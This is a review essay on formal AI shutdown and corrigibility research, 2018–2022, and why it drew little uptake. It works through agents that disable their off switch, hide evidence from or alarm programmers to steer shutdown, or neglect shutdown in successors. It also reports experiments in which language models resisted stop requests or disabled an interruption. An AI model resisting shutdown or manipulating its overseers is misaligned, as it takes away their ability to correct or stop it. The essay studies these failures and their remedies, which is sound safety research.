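# How little attention formal AI shutdown and incentive research received, 2018–2022, and why

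## The shutdown problem and the formal papers of 2018–2022

The shutdown problem is how to build an artificial agent that pursues a goal without preventing or causing the pressing of its own off switch. It is a small part of corrigibility, a topic in AI safety that concerns an agent's readiness to let authorised people correct, change or stop it. Three researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and one at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave the problem its standard mathematical form in a 2015 workshop paper. Between 2018 and 2022 a few others extended the mathematics by proving theorems about incentives. An incentive here is a reason, arising from an agent's goal and situation, to observe or influence some part of the world. Whether other people used these theorems varies from paper to paper, and is a separate question from whether the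 theorems are correct.

### How a score gives an agent a reason to guard its switch

An agent without a survival instinct can still resist shutdown if it has a task that it cannot finish while switched off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a line from co-author Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of test environments from the AI laboratory DeepMind, built a case small enough to work out by hand. A simulated robot crosses a warehouse floor made of squares. Reaching the goal earns 50 points and every step costs 1. The direct route runs through a square where, half the time, an interruption freezes the robot on the spot until the episode ends at step 100, and the robot goes on losing a point per step. Off to one side lies a button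 that disables the interruption. The direct route takes 8 steps and the detour over the button 12, according to Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, who ran language models in the same warehouse. The expected scores are then:

- direct route: ½ × (50 − 8) + ½ × (−100) = −29
- route over the button: 50 − 12 = 38

An agent that maximises this score will disable the switch, even though the score contains no term for staying switched on. It would still do so if the chance of interruption were only 3%, which is just above the break-even point.

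The designers want the robot to take the 8-step walk. They grade it on a second score, which it can't see and which matches the visible score only in episodes without an interruption. In those episodes, the 8-step walk scores 42 and the route over the button scores 38. Gallego described the floor's layout and mechanics to Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, without mentioning safety. The model took the route over the button in all three set-ups without safety feedback. When Gallego added a one-bit warning for each dangerous step, the model settled on the direct route.

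The warehouse is an example of a Markov decision process (MDP), the model behind many of the later theorems. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule giving the probability of each next state, which depends only on the current state and action. A reward function scores the agent by assigning a number to each state or action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected reward. Most authors discount later rewards, so an optimal policy maximises the expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. We can work out by hand, before training any robot, that a robot following the optimal policy in the warehouse walks over the button.

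A trained policy, the behaviour a neural network has after training, need not be optimal for the reward its developers trained it on. Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms in their environments. With some tuning, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but struggled to reach the maximum in the environments that test robustness. A theorem about optimal policies does not directly apply to a network whose policy is not optimal.

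### The 2015 corrigibility paper

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute set four requirements for a corrigible agent. It must tolerate or assist correction, not manipulate or deceive its programmers, repair its safety measures or at least report when they break, and stay correctable as it changes itself or builds new systems. They tried to formalise only a simpler case, an agent with one shutdown button. MIRI had announced the paper in October 2014, in *New paper*, after a workshop on AI and ethics accepted it.

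The paper sets five desiderata for the agent's utility function, which scores whole courses of events where a reward function scores single states or actions:

1. It gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It gives no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It gives no incentive to press the button or otherwise bring about the press.
4. It gives an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as those also obey shutdown commands.
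5. Otherwise the agent maximises its normal goal.

Later writers have shortened the list. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) treats a version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley as a leading formulation, and that version leaves out the demand about successors. Thorstad also drops the ban on causing shutdown, because it may be good for an agent to encourage people to stop it when its actions would end in catastrophe.

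In the formal model, the agent acts, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The obvious design scores the agent by its normal goal if nobody presses the button and by a shutdown goal if somebody does. The difficulty is deciding how many points shutdown should be worth. Suppose the normal goal is worth 10 points and there is an even chance of a press. The agent can cut that chance to one in ten, say by hiding evidence from the programmers, or raise it to nine in ten by alarming them. Either trick lowers its score by 1 point if nobody presses the button. If shutdown is worth 0, the agent's expected score is 5 if it leaves things alone and 8.1 if it hides the evidence. If shutdown is worth 20, its expected score is 15 if it leaves things alone and 18.9 if it alarms the programmers. Neither trick improves the expected score when shutdown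 is worth between 7.75 and 10.25, and this range narrows as the tricks lower the score by less. Soares and colleagues proved the general result that the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press if shutdown is valued too low, or to cause it if shutdown is valued too high.

A designer could aim for the middle of the band, but the band moves. An agent that wins the lottery suddenly has more to lose from shutdown, and an agent that suffers a setback has less. Utility indifference is a method that adjusts the agent's score so that it expects the same value whether or not the button is pressed. The idea goes back to Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, who imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator and an AI that counts being blown up as no worse than a successful rebellion, so that it has no reason to go after the guard. In the 2015 version, whatever the agent's first action a,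 the score after a press is the shutdown score plus a correction:

f(a) = E[normal score | no press, a] − E[shutdown score | press, a]

The first term pays the agent for what it loses by shutting down. The second takes away what it would gain.

Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down when someone presses the button, and that it will not give up anything, however small, merely to change the probability of a press. But the design fails because, before the press, the agent behaves exactly like one with the normal goal that believes the button will never be pressed.

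If the agent writes software for a fleet of construction machines, for example, making them obey the shutdown signal takes a little effort. The agent has no reason to make that effort, because it acts as if the signal will never come. It therefore fails the requirement to preserve shutdown behaviour in the successors it builds whenever doing so would set back its normal goal even slightly.

The other failure is that the agent can have an incentive to interfere with the button. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, its expected score is 10, because it counts only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and in those the coin always lands heads. The agent therefore builds the arm and causes its own shutdown, which the third desideratum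 rules out. By the same reasoning, it would remove an arm that pressed the button on heads, which the second desideratum rules out. Soares and colleagues thought a different treatment of conditional reasoning might fix this failure, but they were less hopeful about fixing the one involving the machines.

They concluded that no solution yet existed, and that one might require giving up utility maximisation altogether. They stressed that the button was a toy model for studying how to remove bad incentives, and that they did not expect to fit real machines with one. The puzzle was also meant to attract outside researchers, according to MIRI's later account, which is reproduced in the forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*. MIRI held workshops for mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, but by its account nobody came up with a really good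 idea. It recalls that grantmakers and journal editors had trouble seeing what the problem was, and that a surprising number of people took the puzzles as a sign that MIRI expected AI to be simple and mathematical. MIRI now wishes it had spoken of a "preference-learning problem" instead of shutdown. These are the recollections of an interested party. One commenter under the post blamed the set-up, arguing that assuming a perfect maximiser of expected utility with neatly separate beliefs and goals makes the problem somewhere between hard to reason about and unsolvable.

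### The papers that followed

A rival approach appeared within two years. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot does not know how much its plan is worth to a human. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If the plan is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5, because a rational human will allow the plan only if it is good. The robot has a reason to leave its off switch working because the human's decision carries information about the plan's worth. This argument weakens as the human becomes more error-prone or the robot more certain. The game belongs to a family of models called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), or assistance games, in which a machine serves a person whose preferences it must infer.

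The formal work whose reception is in question consists of four groups of papers:

- On assistance games, Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, which later authors cite under 2018, shows that a programming error in the robot's reward function can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command.
- On causal influence diagrams, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, merge preprints of 2019 and 2020 into a method for reading an agent's possible incentives off a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities.
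- On agent design, Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, the start of a series of three papers, constructs a safety layer and proves that it meets all five of the 2015 desiderata in a large class of environments.
- On power-seeking, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which usually means staying switched on; a 2022 paper by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extends the result to other kinds of decision-maker.

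### What counts as uptake

Uptake means use of a result by people other than its authors. They may cite it, discuss it, adopt it in a research agenda, or do further work on it, and these take very different amounts of effort.

Citing a paper may take only a few seconds. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2015 paper and both of Turner's papers in a parenthesis of eight works, to support the remark that theory suggests agents may resist shutdown. The researchers then insert stop requests into recorded tasks and log how seven language models respond, in 63,000 trials. The most resistant model failed to comply in 11.7 per cent of trials on one set of tasks. The experiment is useful, but it does not depend on any theorem.

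A paper counts as discussed if a reader has followed its argument, even a hostile reader. Thorstad, for example, devotes a section to a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar that builds on Turner's work. The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data, however that function treats new situations. Thorstad finds this implausible for current systems because they generalize to new cases. A model that would not steal a garden snake, for instance, is unlikely to steal an albino one. He concludes that the theorem adds no significant evidence that dangerous agents would be hard to shut down. For measuring uptake, the length of his analysis matters more than its conclusion. Forum threads also count as discussion.

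A research agenda is a published statement of the problems an organisation intends to work on, and a problem listed in one can attract money for salaries and computers. DeepMind's gridworlds are at most a partial early example, because a test suite doesn't commit anyone to further research. Leike and colleagues did put safe interruptibility first in their list of eight problems, and they cited the 2015 paper to explain why an agent might interfere with its off switch.

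Further work is the most demanding form of attention, because someone has to do something new with the result. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises the negative findings of 2015. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata across a class of decision problems in which the agent can shut itself off or tamper with its own reward. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends the idea of giving an AI shutdown as its goal against the 2015 objection that such a system would manipulate people into switching it off. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, uses three later theorems by Thornley to argue that regulators should rely on permissions and outside controls, because nobody can guarantee a stop from inside the agent. These works are good evidence that people used research on the shutdown problem, but much weaker evidence about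 the papers of 2018–2022, since the results they use here date from before or after those years.

Two things complicate any count. The field is small, so some of the people who use a method also developed it. Everitt and colleagues list six works that had already used their diagrams, and Everitt is an author of three of them. It is also hard to interpret a paper's failure to mention earlier work. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes corrigibility as, to its authors' knowledge, still an open problem, more than four years after Holtman published a design with a proof that it met all of the 2015 desiderata. Someone who had never heard of that design could have written this, as could someone who had studied it and thought the desiderata too narrow.

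## Citation counts and forum scores

A citation count is a weak measure of use, but it is the easiest one to compare across papers, and a paper that hardly anyone cites has probably had little influence on published research. The table below covers the formal papers of 2018–2022 and, for comparison, four better-known papers of 2016–2019.

The formal papers include *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021), in which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to study when an agent has reason to interfere with the process that gives it rewards. Another is Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022).

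The off-switch game is one of the four comparison papers. The second, *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016), proves that some learning algorithms do not learn to avoid or seek interruptions, and that others need only a small change to have the same property. The third, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), considers what happens if training produces a network that is itself an optimiser with its own goal. The fourth, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017), describes training an agent on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. Developers later used this approach to train chatbots.

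The two right-hand columns show whether two recent formal papers on corrigibility cite each work. One is *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University, in its January 2026 workshop version. The other is *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto.

| Paper | Year and venue | Citations | Cited in *Core Safety Values* | Cited by Hudson |
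|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal papers** | | | | |
| Carey, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* | preprint 2017; AIES 2018 | none confirmed | no | no |
| Holtman, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* | preprint 2019 | 9 (unconfirmed) | no | no |
| Everitt and colleagues, reward tampering | *Synthese* 2021 | 50 (Scopus, undated) | yes | no |
| Everitt, Carey and colleagues, *Agent Incentives* | AAAI 2021 | none confirmed | no | no |
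| Turner and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* | preprint 2019; NeurIPS 2021 | 61 (unconfirmed) | no | no |
| Turner and Tadepalli, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers* | NeurIPS 2022 | none confirmed | no | no |
| **Comparison papers** | | | | |
| Orseau and Armstrong, *Safely Interruptible Agents* | UAI 2016 | none confirmed | yes | yes |
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, *The Off-Switch Game* | preprint 2016; IJCAI 2017 | none confirmed | yes | yes |
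| Christiano and colleagues, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | NeurIPS 2017 | none confirmed | yes | no |
| Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization* | preprint 2019 | over 500 (unconfirmed) | no | yes |

*Synthese* is a philosophy journal. The other venues are AI conferences.

### Citations per year

Only the figure of 50 for the reward-tampering paper comes from an established citation index, Scopus, by way of the Australian National University's research portal. The figures of 9 and 61 come from aggregator websites and are too weak to rely on heavily. The figure of over 500 is weaker still, since its only source is pumacp's *LN*, one reader's study notes on a personal website.

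With that warning, three of the papers make a fair comparison, because all three first appeared in 2019. Spread over the seven years to 2026, the counts come to:

- Holtman: 9 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.3 citations a year
- Turner and colleagues: 61 ÷ 7 ≈ 8.7 a year
- Hubinger and colleagues: at least 500 ÷ 7 ≈ 71 a year

If the counts are a few years old, the true rates are higher, but the ratios hold as long as the counts date from about the same time. Only a very large error would bring Holtman level with Hubinger and colleagues. The gap between 61 for the power-seeking paper and 50 for the reward-tampering paper means much less, because the two figures come from different kinds of source and their order could easily be reversed.

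Citation rates also depend on the starting date. Turner's paper circulated for two years before the NeurIPS conference published it in 2021. Counted from the conference, its rate rises from 8.7 to 12.2 citations a year. A big conference also brings readers, which may explain part of Turner's lead over Holtman, whose paper stayed a preprint. Conference publication can't explain all the differences, because *Risks from Learned Optimization* was also a preprint and has by far the largest of the four counts.

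Citations of a paper are also split between its versions. *The Off-Switch Game* is in the main proceedings of the 2017 IJCAI conference, but both Nayebi and Hudson cite a workshop version from the same year. An index that fails to merge the two will undercount the paper. Indexes also differ in coverage. Rankless' *Tom Everitt*, an online profile of the DeepMind researcher, lists 16 papers with 135 citations in total. If the paper that Scopus lists with 50 citations is among them, and that count is right, the other fifteen share 85, or fewer than six each on average. This looks low for a co-author of DeepMind's gridworlds, so Rankless probably misses many citations.

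Excluding self-citations would lower some of these counts. If both later papers in Holtman's series cite the first, as one would expect, at most seven of its nine citations, or about one a year, come from other people. The work on influence diagrams has the same problem. Causal Incentives, the working group that develops them, lists three papers from AAAI 2022, on objectives that rule out manipulation, the value of information, and unfair predictions. Carey and Everitt co-wrote all three. If those papers cite *Agent Incentives*, they raise its count without showing that anyone outside the group took it up.

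### How large the field was

The field was tiny, so nine citations meant more than they would in cancer research, where they would be next to nothing. The best evidence on the field's size comes from *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, a catalogue that Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel published in December 2020. TAI is transformative artificial intelligence, or AI that could change society as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors judge research organisations and to give later reviewers a base to build on.

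The compilers admitted a work only if it was motivated by concern about transformative AI, had real content on safety, and addressed other researchers. They left out papers that researchers would probably have written without that concern. They divided the works into technical safety, which includes corrigibility, and "meta" safety, which covers forecasting, governance and strategy. The core of the database is about 360 papers, books and reports that 17 safety-focused organisations produced from 2016 to 2020, and the compilers aimed to make this part nearly complete. Another 570 or so items cover earlier years, blog posts and other organisations less thoroughly.

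The compilers' core excludes papers with no link to a safety organisation. Holtman describes his safety research as self-funded, and his 2019 paper lists only a city, Eindhoven, where other papers name an institution. Anyone who relied on the core to survey the field would probably have missed his paper.

Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical papers from all sources in 2019 and 82 in 2020, or about 87 a year. At that rate, Holtman's 1.3 citations a year would mean that about one paper in seventy cited Holtman, and Turner's 8.7 would mean that one in ten cited Turner. These shares are overestimates, because the field has grown a great deal since 2020 and some citations come from outside it. But they suggest that Turner's total of 61 citations was respectable for a theorem paper in a field of this size, and that Holtman's total of nine was low even for this field.

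The database also recorded a 32 per cent fall in technical papers from the safety organisations, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. Output fell at all the largest contributors, including DeepMind and OpenAI. This may not reflect declining interest in technical work, because the drop across all organisations was only 11 per cent, from 92 to 82. By subtraction, papers with no link to a safety organisation rose from 19 to 32. With blog posts included, the total rose from 125 to 161.

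Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall. Most of it was in conference papers, but the pandemic does not easily explain this, because conference papers on governance and strategy increased in the same year. They also compiled the 2020 figures before the year was over, when many authors had yet to report new papers to their organisations. They cautioned readers against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. The figures also cover all of "technical safety", from robustness to decision theory, so the total could fall while work on shutdown and incentives grew, or rise while that work shrank.

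They were just as wary of citations. They wrote that a citation count measures, at best, how much people discuss a paper, and that the most discussed topics on Twitter aren't the most important ones either. They noticed that papers on the borderline of the field, such as those about interpreting neural networks, can dominate a ranking because they have a wider audience. The paper by Christiano and colleagues has a wider audience too, since anyone who trains a chatbot on human feedback has a reason to cite it, whatever they think about the risks of advanced AI. A theorem about off switches has no audience outside the field, so it would rank lower on citations even if every safety researcher had read it.

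### Votes and comments

Much of the discussion of these papers took place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked websites where researchers post and comment. Riedel and Deibel pointed out that posts there do not collect citations on Google Scholar, and thought vote and comment counts would be a useful substitute. Of the 358 web items in their database, 106 were posts on the Alignment Forum and 38 on LessWrong.

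A forum score is a post's vote total, and a user's karma adds up the votes on everything that person has written on the forum. There are no confirmed scores for the posts that introduced the individual papers, so the available evidence is rougher. Holtman has 542 karma from years of posts and comments. That is about four times the score of a single December 2020 post, an annual review of the alignment literature for donors, which has 137 points. Holtman's karma also includes votes unrelated to theorems, such as the 17 points for a December 2023 job advertisement that drew no comments.

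Turner's work did better. He published the power-seeking results on the forum as *Seeking Power is Often Robustly Instrumental in MDPs*, part of a longer series of posts. The post was included in LessWrong's review of 2019, in which users looked back at that year's posts and voted on which had lasted. It also led to a podcast interview in which Turner explained the paper, *tasp ep 3 optimal policies tend to seek power*, where the host called it tricky to understand but very rewarding. Returning to a post a year later, or spending an hour on its argument, takes more attention than voting on it.

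The form of a post also affects its score. Hubinger and colleagues put their whole paper on the forum as a sequence of posts, one per section, so readers could follow and dispute the argument without opening the paper. Holtman announced his 2019 paper with its abstract and links to the text and the software. A low score for such an announcement may mean that readers disliked the result, or only that few of them followed the link. The comments under these posts are better evidence than the votes, and they belong in the discussion of the individual cases.

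### Who cites the papers now

Hudson and Nayebi both prove theorems about the problem that Soares and colleagues set in 2015, so one would expect them to cite the formal papers of 2018–2022 if those had become part of the standard literature. Of the six formal papers in the table, only the one on reward tampering is cited, and only by Nayebi. The formal papers thus received one of a possible twelve citations, compared with six of a possible eight for the four comparison papers.

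Two lists are a small sample, and Nayebi's has only 26 entries. The lists also aren't fully independent, since Nayebi thanks Hudson for comments on a draft. But neither researcher wrote or co-wrote any paper in the table, so none of the citations are self-citations.

Hudson and Nayebi could have cited the power-seeking theorems to support their claims about agents' incentives, but neither did. Hudson opens with the claim that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal. Turner and colleagues proved a similar result for optimal policies, but Hudson supports the claim with Russell's line about fetching the coffee. Nayebi relies on older, informal arguments about the drives of goal-directed systems. Biyani and colleagues did cite both of Turner's papers for a similar remark. Citing the theorems is evidently optional for a writer who wants to say that agents may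 resist shutdown.

Holtman's absence is harder to explain as a matter of taste. Nayebi writes that existing proposals satisfy the five desiderata "only partially", and gives utility indifference and safe interruptibility as examples. If Nayebi knew of Holtman's proof that a design can meet all five and thought it inadequate, the paper was the natural place to explain why. Hudson goes through earlier proposals one at a time, from utility indifference to Thornley's recent work, and concludes that there has been little progress since 2015. The version of *Corrigibility Transformation* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning still includes the claim that the existing literature offers no goals that are both corrigible and competitive with the alternatives. Holtman's design might well fail Hudson's test of competitiveness, but Hudson doesn't mention it.

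Both lists do include other work by the same circle of researchers. Both cite *Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms* (2023), by Carey and Everitt, which grew out of the work on influence diagrams, and Nayebi makes real use of it. Carey and Everitt set three conditions:

- The agent shuts down when the human tells it to.
- The human tells it to whenever carrying on would be worse than stopping.
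- Stopping at once does no harm on average.

They proved that a person whose agent meets these conditions can expect a benefit of at least zero. Nayebi proves that his own agent meets the first condition and assumes the other two. The last step of his proof applies their theorem to show that his agent is beneficial.

Both papers also cite a 2020 paper by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli on attainable utility preservation, a method for discouraging drastic side effects. Nayebi builds it into his agent, which has five separate scores in strict order of priority: deferring to the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The fourth score comes from Turner's method. The agent keeps track of several side measures, u₁ to uₖ, and pays a penalty for shifting them away from where they would have been if it had done nothing:

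penalty = (1/k) × Σ | E[uᵢ if the agent does nothing] − E[uᵢ after the action] |

Suppose there are four measures, one of which is 1 if people can still reach the off switch and 0 if they can't. An action that blocks the switch and changes nothing else has a penalty of ¼. The five scores are weighted so that no gain on the task can make up for a loss on the others. Hudson mentions Turner's method once, in a list of directions for future research.

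In a citation index, Nayebi's use and Hudson's mention each add one to the paper's total, as does a citation that criticises a paper. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) is a full-length criticism of theorems of the kind Turner proved, and an index would count it the same as a passing citation in parentheses.

A count can also miss work that researchers reuse heavily. Hudson's method lets the agent ignore a request to stop without penalty, then scores each action as if the agent would ignore any such request, with a small bonus if it doesn't. Suppose finishing a task earns 10 points, unplugging the off switch first loses 1, and there is an even chance that someone will ask the agent to stop. Under the original goal, ignoring requests earns 10 points, unplugging the switch 9, and obeying requests an average of 5. Under the new goal, with a bonus of 0.1, obeying requests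 earns 10.1 and unplugging the switch at most 9.1, so the agent leaves the switch alone and obeys.

To test this, Hudson adapted the safe-interruptibility test from DeepMind's gridworlds, using two kinds of interruption square, one for legitimate shutdown commands and one for illegitimate ones. The agent was supposed to disable only the illegitimate kind. Agents trained with Hudson's method usually did so, while agents trained in the other ways Hudson tried almost never did. One of the paper's two original experiments depends on the gridworlds, but they get one entry in its reference list, like every other work cited there.

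## Causal influence diagrams: research inside a major laboratory that few outsiders took up

Causal influence diagrams had most of what an academic idea needs to spread. The main paper appeared in 2021 at AAAI, a leading AI conference. Four of its five authors worked at DeepMind, and the fifth, Ryan Carey, was at Oxford. The group around them released free software, gave a tutorial and wrote a series of introductory posts. The diagrams are also easier to read than most mathematics about shutdown, because the central test is to follow arrows.

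### Nodes, arrows and four questions

Analysts have long drawn influence diagrams to help people make better decisions. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues use them instead to predict what a machine-learning system will do if training makes it good at its objective.

A diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes, a utility node for a score it tries to maximise, and a chance node for any other variable. An arrow means that one variable causally influences another, and the arrows may not form a loop. An arrow into a decision node, called an information link, means that the agent knows that variable when it chooses. The diagram contains no numbers, so a full model also needs a function for each chance and utility node that gives its value based on the nodes that point to it and some random noise.

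A causal influence diagram of the warehouse from DeepMind's gridworlds needs five nodes. Route is the robot's decision, either 8 steps straight to the goal or 12 steps by way of the button. Signal is the coin flip that determines whether an interruption comes. Switch records whether the interruption mechanism still works, Freeze records whether the robot gets stuck, and Score is the utility. Route points to Switch, because stepping on the button disables the mechanism, and to Score, because the robot loses a point for every step. Switch and Signal point to Freeze, which points to Score.

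Everitt and colleagues define four concepts for a diagram with a single decision, and prove a graphical test for each.

| Concept | Question about a variable X | Test on the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent score higher if it knew X before deciding? | With an information link from X added, X carries information about a utility downstream of the decision, beyond what the agent's other observations reveal |
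| Response incentive | Does every optimal policy react to changes in X? | A directed path runs from X to the decision, after deleting useless information links |
| Value of control | Could the agent score higher if it could set X? | A directed path runs from X to a utility, after the same deletion |
| Instrumental control incentive | Does it matter to the agent's score how its decision influences X? | A directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility |

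A rule called d-separation determines which information links are useless. Information passes along a chain of arrows, or between two effects of a common cause, until the agent observes the variable in the middle. It passes between two causes of a common effect only once the agent observes the effect or something further downstream. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an app that recommends how many calories to eat. The app sees the user's step count and an estimate of walking distance based only on that count. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so its link to the decision can be removed. The user's true physical activity would be worth knowing, but the app cannot observe it.

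In the warehouse, the signal has value of information. A robot that knew the result of the coin flip before setting out would go straight to the goal when no interruption was coming and take the detour otherwise, averaging 40 points instead of 38. The signal also has value of control, because a robot that could cancel it would score 42. But no arrow leads from Route to Signal, so the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the signal. It has no response incentive either, because it can't see the signal before setting out.

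If the designers add a warning lamp that shows the robot whether an interruption is coming, the lamp's signal has a response incentive. Everitt and colleagues note that it may be desirable for an AI system to have a response incentive on its shutdown button, so that it shuts down when asked. But this robot would respond to the lamp by disabling the switch, and the test does not distinguish that response from obedience. Everitt, Fox and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in one of the introductory posts and leave it to future work to establish when an agent will respond appropriately.

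### Removing an arrow in the warehouse

The switch lies on the path Route → Switch → Freeze → Score, so the graph allows an instrumental control incentive on it. To find out whether the robot really has one, we need the numbers. The definition requires that, under every optimal policy, some alternative decision d gives

E[U, with X as it would have been under d] ≠ E[U]

where U is the agent's total utility and everything apart from X follows from the decision it actually makes. The robot's best route is the detour, which scores 38. Now suppose it walks those 12 steps but the switch stays as the direct route would have left it, in working order. The robot has an even chance of freezing, and its expected score is ½ × 38 + ½ × (−100) = −31. The two values differ, so the incentive exists.

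The designers could bolt a cover over the button, which removes the arrow from Route to Switch. No path then runs from the decision through the switch, so the instrumental control incentive is gone. The value of control remains, because Switch still leads to Score through Freeze. The robot now expects −29 on the direct route and would score 42 if the switch were broken, a difference of 71 points. If the robot later gained another way to reach the switch, such as messaging a technician, the arrow and the incentive would both return.

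Alternatively, they could leave the button uncovered and remove the arrow from Freeze to Score by scoring each route as if the robot never froze. The direct route is then worth 42 and the detour 38, so the robot walks straight to the goal. This removes both the instrumental control incentive and the value of control on the switch. But the robot has no reason to keep the switch working. If the button happened to lie on the shortest route, the robot would step on it and disable the switch as a side effect, and the correct test result would still be no incentive.

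Carey and Everitt (2023) make the same point about utility indifference in *Human Control*. Utility indifference removes the agent's instrumental control incentive on the shutdown instruction, but the agent may still fail to preserve equipment that matters only during shutdown. Lacking this incentive is therefore a much weaker property than corrigibility.

### What the tests leave open

The tests are exact in that no choice of numbers can produce the incentive if the required path is missing, and at least one choice will if the path is present. A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible.

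The graph also doesn't show how strong the incentive is. If the chance of an interruption in the warehouse fell from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the graph would stay the same. The direct route would be worth 40.58 points and the detour 38, so the robot would leave the button alone. By the formal definition, the robot would still have an instrumental control incentive, because a disabled switch would raise its score on the direct route to 42. But a gain of 1.42 points doesn't justify 4 extra steps. Everitt and colleagues say their results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. They add that the modeller must already know the causal relationships, and that diagrams are poorly suited to relationships that change over time.

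The restriction to one decision matters for shutdown because an agent typically acts both before and after the human's instruction. Carey and Everitt's diagram of the shutdown problem, for example, has a decision at each of these points. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two workarounds. One is to hold all but one decision fixed, although a real agent might change the others too. The other is to treat a whole policy as a single decision, which hides the step at which an incentive arises.

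Finally, the definitions concern optimal policies. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts something as an agent only if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. A trained policy that no longer learns generally doesn't qualify, but the training process would have produced a different policy had those effects been different. On this view, an incentive diagram describes what training rewards, which the finished network may or may not have learned to pursue.

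### Revisions from 2019 to 2022

The theory was corrected several times, mostly by its own authors. The first theory paper, from 2019, gave tests for what are now called value of information and value of control. Later that year, in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt and three colleagues redrew the leading proposals for safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a common notation so that readers could compare their assumptions.

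Value of information and value of control were too broad for predicting behaviour. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that, under these concepts, a chess program has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if no move could cause this, and a pilot has an incentive to observe the altitude even when the sensors are broken beyond repair. Carey and colleagues therefore added the other two concepts, which cover only what an agent can influence or respond to. The AAAI paper merged the two lines of work. The first theory paper had also promised a second part on several decisions and several agents. The Causal Incentives Working Group lists no paper under that title, though some of its later work on games covers similar ground.

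In 2022 the group turned from diagnosing incentives to removing them. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world delicate if designers find it hard to say what they want there and an agent could easily do harm by interfering. A person's political opinions are an example. A path-specific objective rewards the agent only for effects that do not pass through the delicate part. The designers choose a default action, estimate how the delicate part would have developed under that default, and score every other action as if the delicate part had developed that way. If the switch in the warehouse counts as delicate and the direct route is the default, the detour scores −31, as though the switch still worked, against −29 for the direct route. The robot therefore takes the direct route and leaves the button alone, although nothing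 physically prevents it from stepping there.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path is worth 1 point and the short path 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, unless the person falls in by accident, in which case it takes the short one.

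Farquhar and colleagues' other experiment shows the limits of the method. They simulated a system that recommends articles to ten types of user, whose tastes drift towards whatever they see. When they treated users' tastes as delicate, the drift slowed with little loss of accuracy, but it didn't stop, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its unintended effects are harmless. They call this condition stability and consider it hard to prove.

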